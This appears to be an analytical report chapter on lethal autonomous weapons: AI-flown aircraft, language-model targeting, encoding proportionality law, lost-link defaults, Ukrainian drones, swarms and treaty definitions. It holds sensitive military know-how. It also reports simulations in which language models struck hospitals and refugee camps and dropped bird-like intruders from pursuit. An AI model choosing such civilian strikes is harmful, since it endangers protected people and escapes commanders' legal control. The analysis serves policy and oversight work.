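Flight tests have advanced quickly in 2026, mostly in how AI flies the aircraft. In April an AI agent aboard the X-62, a modified F-16, completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. In July DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot on board who could switch it off. By November uncrewed combat aircraft were flying in formation and carrying out beyond-visual-range tactics under the control of software from the company Shield AI, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis,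 2026).

One of these uncrewed types, the YFQ-44A, fired a live missile at a simulated target in July. The US Air Force said at the time that such aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). The tests are therefore good evidence that software can use real sensor data to manoeuvre a fighter into a firing position, but poor evidence about whether it would make a sound decision to fire.

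Language models are the newest candidates for making this decision. A commander can give them an objective and constraints in ordinary sentences, without a programmer. In *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), one model plans how to guard a checkpoint using a list of written rules, and a second model checks the plans against those rules. One rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another makes defensive monitoring the default if intent is ambiguous. No sensor measures intent, so the effect of these rules depends on what evidence the model treats as confirming it.

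Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested how much of the decision to leave to a language model. Four simulated defenders, each with its own model, had to stop intruders from entering a protected area. At low authority, the model could only choose among weightings and priorities that people had written in advance. At high authority, it set the weights itself and could multiply the value of pursuing an intruder by anything from 0 to 2, where 0 removed that intruder from pursuit. With a low-cost model, high authority raised the share of episodes in which an intruder got through by 38 percentage points. A much stronger model at high authority did about as well as the low-cost one at low authority.

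The stronger model did better when the simulation added birds and civilian drones, with a picture of each object. In five episodes it lost no defenders to collisions with these objects, while each team using the low-cost model lost between three and five. But when intruders looked like birds, the stronger model dropped them from pursuit in about 60 percent of its decisions. A one-sentence warning in its instructions cut this to between 0 and 25 percent, so whoever writes the instructions can shift the choice of target as much as whoever sets a penalty.

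The simulation was deliberately simple. Ullah and colleagues paused it while the models generated their answers, which took a median of two seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers half a kilometre in that time.

A language model also weighs considerations in ways that nobody specified. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which models played national governments and chose up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on military and dual-use targets, and on purely civilian ones such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

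All three models are now old, none had special military training, and choosing from a national menu is very different from choosing between two vehicles. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how a weapon built today might behave. Drinkall's conclusion that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk is more durable. The models faced the same scenarios and the same menu, yet behaved as if they placed different values on civilian lives. A buyer also cannot assume that a generally capable model knows the rules, because *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found systematic failures when it tested 21 models on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics.

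### Can designers write the law into the constraints?

If a penalty can always lose to a big enough gain, an obvious remedy is to make the law a constraint. Arkin's ethical governor, mentioned earlier as a program that would block unlawful attacks, is the best-known design. It sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon that would carry it out, and works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
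2. It checks these against a list of prohibitions, and a single violation blocks the strike.
3. It checks that at least one order for this mission positively requires the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to others, and blocks the strike if even that harm is too great for the target's importance.

In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

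The system worked as designed in the second test. A table set out how much collateral damage was acceptable at each of five levels of military importance, and the convoy's level allowed a small amount. The numbers were invented for the demonstration, but a governor used in combat would need real ones, and the person who filled in the table would have decided what happened to the people in the taxi.

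In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outlined a fuller system modelled on the commander's targeting cycle. It predicts the results of each possible attack, estimates the military advantage (MA) and the incidental harm to civilians (IH), and then applies explicit tests. The test for proportionality is:

an attack is lawful only if IH / MA ≤ p

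Here p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. A second test picks the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, to satisfy the duty to minimise civilian harm. Other tests remove attacks that would break a weapons treaty or fail to meet the commander's goals.

If 9.2 and 5.1 stand for military advantage and the number of civilians stands for harm, candidate A has a ratio of about 0.33 and candidate B has a ratio of 0. A is therefore lawful if p is 0.5 but unlawful if p is 0.25. The second test selects B whatever the value of p, because no ratio can be lower than 0. If it were used to compare different targets, it would rank a nearly worthless truck in an empty field above an enemy headquarters with one civilian nearby. Kwik and colleagues mainly describe it as a way to compare weapons, timings and methods, a use that makes more sense.

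#### Proportionality has no agreed scale

Critics object that nobody can supply a value for p, so any number would be arbitrary and the formula would only look precise. The law prohibits "excessive" harm but sets no number of civilian deaths that destroying a tank would justify, and experienced commanders may disagree about the same strike. Military advantage is also hard to measure, because the value of a vehicle depends on what the rest of the army is trying to do that day.

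Kwik and colleagues accept that commanders don't put these quantities into numbers and that lawyers often describe the assessment as qualitative and subjective. They argue that if the law sets no rigid method for estimating advantage and harm, it leaves room for a learned model to do it. In their design, people would score many possible outcomes on values such as military advantage and civilian life, and the model would learn to predict those scores. The tests that use the estimates would stay explicit, so that an investigator could see which tests a strike had passed or failed.

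This is a fair answer to the objection that the law forbids numbers, but it doesn't justify any particular number. A commander's subjective judgement has some authority because it concerns a real situation and the commander can be held to account for it. A model that averages the labels of fifty officers produces a judgement about this vehicle that none of them made. The average also hides any wide disagreement among the officers.

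Another reply is that commanders already weigh lives against military advantage, and a number only makes that tradeoff visible. Drinkall's measure of civilian harm, for example, adapts a casualty figure from military doctrine. Officers and lawyers can debate a p of 0.5 before a war, which they can't do with a colonel's intuition. But a fixed p will be applied to cases that the people who set it never discussed. A cap on expected deaths can rule out a strike, but a strike below the cap may still be excessive if the target hardly matters.

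The most convincing reply is to let the machine decide less. Kwik and colleagues point out that the proportionality test does not apply where no civilians are at risk, which may be the case far out at sea. Elsewhere, designers could set p so strictly that nearly everyone would call the permitted strikes proportionate, and have the weapon refer all other strikes to a commander or hold fire. The missing scale would then matter much less. But the software would still need a reliable count of the civilians, and an armed force under pressure would be tempted to relax the setting.

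*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes another way to keep commanders involved. Rules of engagement and the commander's intent would run as software clauses, and some classes of attack would require an "allow" verdict from the separately run legal software of several designated officers. This would prevent one hacked component from authorising force by itself. But the software gives its verdicts at machine speed, so the officers' judgement must already be in it. If they all misjudged the same kind of situation beforehand, all the verdicts would be wrong. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

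### The French line between following rules and changing them

All these designs assume that the weights and limits stay as people set them. The Defense Ethics Committee uses this condition to separate the weapons France may use from those it renounces. Under Guidelines 6 and 7, as described earlier, only the chain of command can change a weapon's employment framework, even in an emergency. Guideline 5 requires command to evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions, and allows only the chain of command to cancel a mission in progress or change its targets. Guideline 9 calls for clear conditions on any machine learning that continues during a mission.

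The committee's main reason is constitutional. French military leaders answer for the use of force under the authority of the president and the government, who must remain free to direct the armed forces. A weapon that set itself new aims would break that chain of command. The committee also says that a weapon that adapts in an emergency has a tactical advantage but may depart from doctrine. If its behaviour changes in service, what it can do may no longer match what commanders intend or what soldiers have trained for.

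The committee's own text supports the complaint that France has renounced only weapons nobody wants. In Geneva in 2019, France described LAWS as systems that can alter their own mission without human validation and use lethal force without any human control or oversight. The committee calls this an extreme level, at which a system could get completely out of control, and notes that such systems "do not yet exist". Military commanders would probably not want one. The French renunciation doesn't cover existing weapons that make the final selection of a target within parameters that people set. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives anti-radar weapons, anti-tank weapons and some long-range anti-ship missiles as examples.

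A French parliamentary report of July 2020 defined LAWS more broadly, as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The munition in the running example would meet this definition but not the committee's.

The complaint is slightly overstated, however. The committee admits that in exceptional cases a commander might accept a weapon that overrides its specifications, because this could bring an operational advantage. For example, if an unfamiliar type of enemy vehicle appeared after launch and jamming had cut the data link, a munition that could add the new type to its own target list would be useful. The French rule forbids such a weapon. Some armies may well want one, so France does give something up by renouncing it.

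But this admission makes the line look less firm. A summary on the website AI-Regulation.com, *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion*, quotes the claim that there is a "difference in nature" between the two categories, since a PALWS cannot be deployed without human intervention. A naval mine would also meet that condition, because somebody has to lay it. The committee says the line has to rest on technical and organisational safeguards and on proper use. It even accepts that a PALWS may carry learning software capable of changing its rules during a mission, provided the chain of command prevails. Two weapons could therefore run nearly the same software and fall on opposite sides of the line because only one has effective safeguards.

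Suppose the munition's software lowers its own penalty per civilian from 2 to 1 during the flight. It then switches from candidate B to candidate A, although the class of target, the square and the time limit are unchanged. Whether it has left its framework depends on whether command wrote the penalty into that framework. The guidelines mention "constraints" and rules of engagement but not the weights in a score. Command would have to fix those weights too for the framework to protect the three civilians.

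The larger gap in the French committee's rule is that it requires limits on space and time but sets no maximum for either. A munition complies with the rule if it obeys a framework covering a whole province for a month, but breaks it by adding a single vehicle type to a narrow target list. The rule is a good safeguard against a weapon departing from its orders during a mission, but it does much less to limit how many choices those orders leave to the weapon.

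### How engineers validate decision software

Testing is one way to check that a weapon stays within its framework. Campbell describes the usual sequence for drones, in which engineers run the software in a simulator, then on the real hardware connected to a simulator, and then in flight. Each stage costs more than the last and covers fewer situations. A simulator can present millions of pairs like A and B, but only with the kinds of civilians and vehicles that its designers thought to include.

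Formal methods offer stronger assurance for a narrower claim. Engineers write a requirement in logic, such as "never attack outside the square", and prove that the software satisfies it in every state of a mathematical model. Campbell noted in 2011 that such tools mostly handled simple models with little or no uncertainty, and called for guarantees that would hold with a stated probability. The proof applies to the real weapon only if the model's assumptions hold. If an enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position, it can strike a village outside the square even though its software was proven to satisfy the requirement.

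Kwik and colleagues would use statistical tests to check the learned parts of their design, such as the predictions of harm, for each intended use. They would use formal and legal analysis to check the explicit tests. One of their formulas shows why the formal and legal analysis is necessary. It is meant to express the rule that, between targets of similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. As written, it selects the first target of a pair if the advantages are similar and the first endangers fewer civilians, and otherwise selects the second. When the advantages differ, the choice therefore depends on which target is listed first. This error is easy to fix in an outline, and a reader can find it only because the rule is written out. A similar error inside a neural network would be much harder to find.

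Engineers can instead put a simple guard around a learned agent they don't fully understand. Ryan reports that, alongside the X-62 intercepts, a second programme installed another company's agent in the aircraft and evaluated safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by operators. Checking the guard is far easier than checking the agent, but a guard can enforce only limits that somebody can state. For example, it can keep an aircraft inside an area, but it can't make the aircraft properly weigh three civilians against a vehicle near a bridge.

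The Defense Ethics Committee wants validation before a weapon enters service and throughout its life, covering both technical performance and how forces use it. It suggests judging each function by both its impact and its level of supervision, with the most thorough checks where impact is high and supervision is low. An unsupervised decision to attack is the extreme case. Commanders may change a mission, but using the weapon in a new kind of setting should go through a regulated process. The committee also suggests keeping machine learning off-line, so that people control the data and the changes. This seems sensible, because a weapon that learns in flight differs somewhat from the one engineers tested.

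Testers could also measure how much weight a learned policy or language model gives to civilian lives. They would show it the same scene many times, adding one civilian at a time, and record when it stops attacking or switches to another vehicle. They would have to repeat each version of the scene, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The results would give a commander an approximation of the missing penalty, at least for scenes like those tested. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI, and these tests could start to answer one of them now.

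## What does communication do, and what if the link fails?

The penalty per civilian, the edge of the square and the class of target are all set in the munition's software before it takes off. If the commander learns ten minutes later that doctors have opened a clinic beside one of the vehicles, only a data link can carry that news to the weapon. This is usually a radio link, sometimes relayed by a satellite or another aircraft. Some pilots in Ukraine instead steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam.

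Messages travel in both directions and differ enormously in size:

| Direction | Message | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew to munition | Orders and limits | Stay out of the north-east corner of the square | Small |
| Crew to munition | Answer to a request | Permission to attack vehicle B | Small |
| Crew to munition | Recall or abort | End the mission, or break off this attack | Small |
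| Munition to crew | Sensor pictures | Live video of the road | Very large |
| Munition to crew | Request for permission | A still picture of vehicle B with its location | Medium |
| Munition to crew | Report | Position, fuel, a camera fault, the start of an attack | Small |

An abort command may need only a few dozen bytes, but the person sending it must first know that the attack is going wrong. They usually learn this from pictures sent over the link, which take up nearly all of its capacity.

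The Defense Ethics Committee wants mechanisms that keep people in control of a PALWS, including emergency deactivation "if necessary". An enemy who could imitate the deactivation command could disarm every munition in the air, so the weapon has to check who sent each command and ignore any it can't verify.

### How delay and bandwidth limit control

Suppose that a picture takes one second to reach the crew, the operator takes two seconds to react, and the command takes another second to arrive. An abort then works only if the munition is still further from its target than:

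speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay)

A munition diving at 50 metres per second travels 200 metres in four seconds. If an abort takes that long to take effect, an operator who first notices a child when the munition is 150 metres away will send the abort too late, even though the link is working.

Low bandwidth, meaning that a link can carry little data each second, can also leave the crew with an outdated picture. A still picture of 100 kilobytes takes 0.4 seconds to send at 2 megabits per second, but 40 seconds at 20 kilobits per second. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers about 330 metres in that time, so the crew would be approving an attack on a vehicle that had already left the scene in the picture. An abort command would still get through the slow link in a fraction of a second.

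| State of the link | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|
| Live video with almost no delay | Find a vehicle and steer the munition into it |
| Live video with a delay of a few seconds | Choose a vehicle, let the munition steer, and abort early in the dive |
| One still picture every 40 seconds | Approve or refuse a vehicle, if the munition waits for the answer |
| Short messages only | Recall the munition or shrink its area because of news from elsewhere |
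| No link | Nothing |

Jamming can move a crew down this table within seconds. A jammer drowns out a signal at the receiver. The receiver for commands is in the munition, probably close to the enemy's jammers, while the receiver for pictures is with the crew. Commands may therefore fail before the pictures do, and the crew could watch their munition dive towards an ambulance without being able to stop it.

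Tessier and Dehais use "neglect" for both communication delays and moments when the operator is absent or busy. In each case the machine gets no timely instruction. They also describe degrees of authority. An operator who can take back the steering at any time has more authority than one who must wait for the machine to release it, and an agent has a "control guarantee" when nobody can take control away from it. When the link fails, the munition acquires that guarantee, whether or not anyone intended it. If the link returns at the last moment, the crew regains control of a weapon that may be in the middle of an attack they know nothing about.

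### Fifteen minutes without a link

In the running example, the link fails at minute 10 and the munition strikes at minute 25. In those 15 minutes, a vehicle driving at 30 km/h can travel 7.5 km. If it was in the middle of the square when the crew last saw it, it could have reached any of the four corners in just over 14 minutes, or left the square. The operator's last picture therefore gives almost no information about where the vehicle is when the munition strikes.

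A parked vehicle is easier to find again, but the people around it can change. Somebody walking at 5 km/h covers 1.25 km in 15 minutes, so a person from a village a kilometre away could reach the vehicle before the strike. With the invented rates of change from the earlier example, the chance that the commander's assessment still holds after 15 minutes is about 94 percent in the empty desert and 47 percent at the edge of the town.

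*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes an American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile from the 1980s. If it found no ship where the crew expected one, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. The radius of such an area grows in proportion to the time since launch, so the area grows with the square of that time. For a vehicle that can drive in any direction at 30 km/h, the area is about 177 square kilometres after 15 minutes and 707 after half an hour. There is still only one intended target, but a larger area will usually contain more objects that the software could mistake for it.

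Work also describes LOCAAS, a munition much like the one in the running example. It was meant to hunt mobile missile launchers and could search about 160 square kilometres for anything that matched its target library. American developers tested it successfully, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. Work says a data link could have solved this but would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

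### What should a weapon do when it loses its link?

Designers have to choose a default, the action the weapon takes if it hears nothing for a set time. There are five main options:

| Default | Effect on human control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Nobody is attacked without the crew's approval | A jammer is enough to defeat the weapon, and many munitions can't land |
| Loiter | The crew keeps the decision if the link comes back | Fuel runs out, so the weapon needs a second default |
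| Self-destruct | The attack ends for good | Wreckage falls on whatever is below |
| Continue to a target already chosen | A person's choice stands, but the facts behind it get older | The people nearby may have changed |
| Search for a new target | Only the limits set before launch remain | The software alone picks the victim |

The first three options protect human control but carry a military disadvantage. An enemy who discovers that a munition turns back when it loses its link will jam every link they can. This gives armed forces a strong reason to prefer the last two options, and that reason grows stronger as jamming increases.

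Continuing to a chosen target after the link fails covers very different cases. If the target is a bunker at known coordinates, the weapon can hardly confuse it with another. If it is a vehicle that the camera has followed without a break, the weapon is probably still following the right one. But if the vehicle drives under some trees at minute 12 and the munition finds an armoured vehicle 5 km away at minute 24, the classifier can confirm only the class of what it found, not that it is the same vehicle. The weapon is then searching for a target, although nobody decided that it should.

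One sensible remedy is to limit how old the last human confirmation can be. A commander could allow the munition to finish an attack only if an operator confirmed the target within the past 30 seconds and the camera has kept it in view since. The vehicle can move at most 250 metres in that time. Otherwise the munition would break off the attack. The limit for the bunker could be much longer and would depend mainly on who might walk in.

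### The American rule on lost communications

The United States once had an explicit rule for lost links, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons leave the selection of targets to a person. Engineers had to design them so that, if communications were lost or degraded, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. This ruled out the last default in the table but allowed the other four.

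The rule did not cover weapons that were autonomous from the start, such as the munition in the running example. Most of those needed approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The rule was not an absolute ban for semi-autonomous weapons either, because the same officials could approve one that did not comply with it.

The replacement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), drops this sentence from its policy on semi-autonomous weapons. It exempts them from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to start searching when jammed would therefore still need senior approval, so dropping the sentence changes less in practice than it might seem.

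But the new wording depends on what designers intend, whereas the old rule described what the weapon must not do. The design of the munition that loses its vehicle under the trees and attacks another one was clearly at fault under the 2012 text, but a manufacturer could now argue under the 2023 text that nobody intended the weapon to have an autonomous mode.

Another clause in the 2023 directive still helps, by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only stop. But the clause doesn't stop a munition that is still within those limits, so if the crew authorised a two-hour search of the whole square, the strike at minute 25 complies. The directive also repeats the Pentagon's principle that people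 must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is hard to do once they can't communicate with it.

The directive may change again. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also called for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval. A manufacturer with access to a weapon's software might be able to switch the weapon off. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December.

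A clear lost-link rule would be worth restoring. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For those weapons, the default setting may be the only thing that ensures a person chooses the target.

### How jamming moved guidance on board in Ukraine

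In the war in Ukraine, drones routinely lose their radio link during attacks. Jamming has made thousands of them crash before reaching a target, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. Developers responded by adding onboard software that carries out the last stage of the attack. The pilot flies the drone by radio, finds a target on the screen and locks the software onto it. The software then recognises the target in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the pilot's signal is lost.

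This is the "continue" default over a short distance. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes a module called TFL-1 that takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. At 72 km/h a drone covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, so it explodes less than half a minute after the pilot chooses the target. In an attack described in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, an operator saw an enemy vehicle on the screen and a commander ordered the strike. The link then became unreliable, but the software stayed locked on the vehicle, and other drones confirmed the hit.

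For this kind of attack, onboard guidance probably increases human control, because a jammed drone that has it usually still hits the target a person chose instead of coming down at random.

How often it does so is less certain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The Kyiv Independent reports a similar rise, from 20 to 80 percent, in preliminary results from one brigade, but those results come from the man who makes the product. Neither figure appears to come from a controlled comparison, in which similar pilots attack similar targets with and without the software. Units may also save the better drones for the better opportunities.

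Some users are less impressed. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting, which was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles poorly on uneven ground. Even a reliable hit rate would measure only how often drones reached their targets, not whether pilots had chosen those targets well or who else was there.

The technology has nevertheless spread quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in early 2025, and that the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought that year. According to Trench Art, short-range drones received AI guidance on a large scale during 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. RSIS (2026) judged in July that Russian jamming had failed to keep up.

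CSIS found that the software's target recognition range had risen from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Travelling two kilometres at 72 km/h takes 100 seconds. That is much less than the 15 minutes in the running example, but each increase in range leaves more time for the situation to change after the pilot's choice.

### A drone with no link to lose

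On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian investigators and officers. People had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where it was to choose its exact target by itself. The target was most likely the propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise.

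According to the evidence summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone had a camera but no antenna linking it to an operator, and it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees the attack. But reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed what they were.

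A rule about lost communications would not have affected this weapon, because its designers had chosen in advance to build it without a communications link (the bottom row of the link table). The deaths are also weaker evidence about target recognition than the headlines imply. The drone apparently failed to clear a building, which can also happen to a human pilot. But without a link, nobody could have seen the people sheltering there and steered the drone away or aborted the attack.

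*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability. They may never have seen the target, because the software learns what a category of object looks like and is never shown the target itself. This applies to the Zaporizhzhia drone, but not to the locked-on drones described above, whose pilots saw the target.

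Evidence gathered after a strike can show some of what a jammed drone saw or targeted, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz also says that nobody can verify this. The computer from Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images and the code that, they said, listed its targets. After a Ukrainian test of ten autonomous drones in 2024, the testers sent piloted drones to check the result and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Wreckage and later flights can show what a drone hit and what it was looking for, but they are much less likely to show why it picked one object over another in its last seconds. The Defense Ethics Committee says that qualifying a weapon's critical functions should make investigations after an incident possible.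 For a munition that destroys itself, this would require a recorder that survives the explosion or a link that works until then.

Attacks in which the drone chooses the target still seem to be rare. Meduza reports that both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only against targets an operator had already picked. But Ukraine says Russia has tested fully autonomous attacks in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine has run its own tests in Crimea.

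### When machines communicate with each other

A link can also connect one weapon to another. Work expects future munitions to share information about targets and coordinate their strikes after launch, so that an attacker can send fewer of them. A group that coordinates this way is usually called a swarm. The six drones over Zaporizhzhia were silent, so they may have been only separate weapons going to the same place.

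Members of a swarm first have to agree on what is there. If two munitions each report an armoured vehicle near a bridge, the software must work out whether they have seen two vehicles or the same one twice. Sharing tracks lets one munition follow a vehicle that another has lost behind a hill, but it can also spread one munition's mistake to the others.

In the recognition example, the lenient detector's alarms were right only 32 percent of the time. Munition 1, using this detector, flags a tractor and tells munitions 2 and 3. Munition 2, which has not seen the tractor, passes the report on to munition 3. If munition 3 treats the two messages as independent sightings, it computes a 96 percent probability that the alarm is right. The true figure is still 32 percent, because only one camera has looked at the tractor. Engineers can prevent this error by labelling every sighting with its origin,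 so that the software counts it once, but each munition has to keep the label when it passes the message on.

The swarm then has to divide the targets. Suppose two munitions are at these distances from two vehicles:

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Munition 1 | 2 km | 3 km |
| Munition 2 | 3 km | 7 km |

Assigning munition 1 to vehicle B and munition 2 to vehicle A gives the shortest total distance, 6 km instead of 9. If the link between the munitions fails and each goes for the nearest vehicle, both attack A. Munition 1's target then changes from B to A, even though neither vehicle has changed and the crew's own link may still be working. A person watching only munition 1 could not have predicted this. The change would matter little if the crew had already approved both vehicles, but a great deal if they had approved each pairing of munition and vehicle because of who would be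 nearby when that munition was due to arrive.

Recalling a swarm is also harder than recalling a single munition. If an abort command has an independent 90 percent chance of reaching each of ten munitions, it reaches all ten only about 35 percent of the time. The munitions can raise the odds by relaying the command to one another, if jamming hasn't cut those links too.

Orders between machines fall under the French committee's eighth guideline, which says command must first validate any mission outside the original framework. If munition 1 spots a vehicle outside the square, it cannot send munition 2 after it without that validation. When the link to command is down, nobody can validate the new mission, so munition 1 cannot give the order. The guideline therefore provides a safe default for orders between machines when the link fails.

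The guideline leaves the munitions free within the framework, so munition 1 may send munition 2 to any armoured vehicle in the square without informing a person. It also restricts missions but not the information that munitions share. When munition 1 shares its false track of the tractor, it gives no order. Munition 2 attacks under the orders it already has, which the guideline allows.

Designers could close part of this gap by requiring each munition to confirm a shared track with its own camera before it attacks. A bad report alone could then not cause a strike. This would help less if both munitions ran the same recognition software, since they would tend to make the same errors.

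## Which functions amount to selecting the target?

Suppose munition 2 does confirm a shared track with its own camera, finds an armoured vehicle and attacks it. The crew chose the class of vehicle and the square, and the software picked one vehicle from those in it. Either step could count as "selecting the target". Which one counts affects which weapons a new treaty would cover and who has to check that a target is lawful before the strike.

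Diplomats in Geneva don't use the roboticists' four functions. They describe a weapon with three verbs, "identify", "select" and "engage", which match the functions only roughly. "Engage" matches none of the four, because it means carrying out what the decision function has chosen:

| Function | Closest diplomatic term | Example from the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "Identify" | Labels an object as an armoured vehicle |
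| Situation assessment | None, unless "identify" includes the target's legal status | Works out that the vehicle's crew is surrendering |
| Decision | "Select" | Prefers vehicle B to vehicle A |
| None (carrying out the decision) | "Engage" | Dives and explodes |
| Communication | "Without intervention by a human" | Receives an order to stop, or doesn't |

The gap in the second row matters. A weapon could identify, select and engage a target without assessing the situation at all.

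### From "critical functions" to three verbs

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 to single out the kinds of automation that raise legal and ethical concerns. A missile's autopilot, for example, is not a critical function. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a working paper, reports that the ICRC's first list consisted of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later the ICRC counted the early steps as part of selection, so a weapon that searched for, detected, identified and tracked a target was already "selecting" it.

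Britain drew a different line, between detecting a target and selecting one. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that Phalanx, the ship's gun, can detect a target from parameters that its controller specifies, but cannot both detect and select one through its own reasoning. Britain regarded detection as a technical task that armed forces could automate without much worry, but thought selection might not be. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, counts guns of this type among autonomous weapons. If selecting a target requires the machine's own reasoning, as in the British test, hardly any existing weapon selects its targets. The crew of a Phalanx doesn't pick out the particular missile either, so the British test implies that nobody selects it.

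The American directive of 2023 defines an autonomous weapon by only two functions, as one that can "select and engage targets" on its own after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a single target or a specific group of targets, as long as an operator has selected them.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed these weapons under the 1980 convention, has changed its wording repeatedly. In 2019 it agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. From 2024 the Dutch chair revised a draft, called the "rolling text", as the talks went on. In May 2025 he dropped "identify", reasoning that a weapon normally has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" covers both.

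Many delegations preferred the shorter version because a broad "select" leaves fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could bring in weapons the talks were not meant to cover. The ICRC had once treated identification as part of selection, but now proposed restoring it as a separate function. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.

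One reason why the argument lasted so long is that delegates meant different things by "identify". Sari finds at least five senses, which for the munition would be:

- detecting that something is there
- confirming that this is the very vehicle the crew chose
- matching a vehicle to the stored profile of its class
- building that profile before launch
- judging that the vehicle is a military objective under the law

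The third sense is now dominant in Geneva. However, some delegations welcomed the verb's return because it would bring the text closer to the principle of distinction, which fits the fifth sense. The two senses lead to different results whenever a vehicle matches the profile but the law protects the people in it, as when they are surrendering.

States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon itself. The December text keeps the word but adds that a weapon isn't excluded from the description just because it can be used without killing anyone.

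### What "and" and "or" change

Suppose the munition has an approval step. Its software finds and classifies a vehicle, an operator approves that vehicle, and the munition then attacks it without further help. Whether this weapon counts as autonomous depends on a conjunction:

| Text | Wording | Does it cover the munition with an approval step? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 conclusions | "identification, selection or engagement" | Yes, because one autonomous function is enough |
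| November 2024 draft | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Yes, because it identifies and engages by itself |
| May 2025 draft | "select and engage" | Probably not, because the operator makes the last choice |
| December 2025 and June 2026 drafts | "identify, select, and engage" | No, because the operator does the selecting |

Without the approval step, all four versions would cover it.

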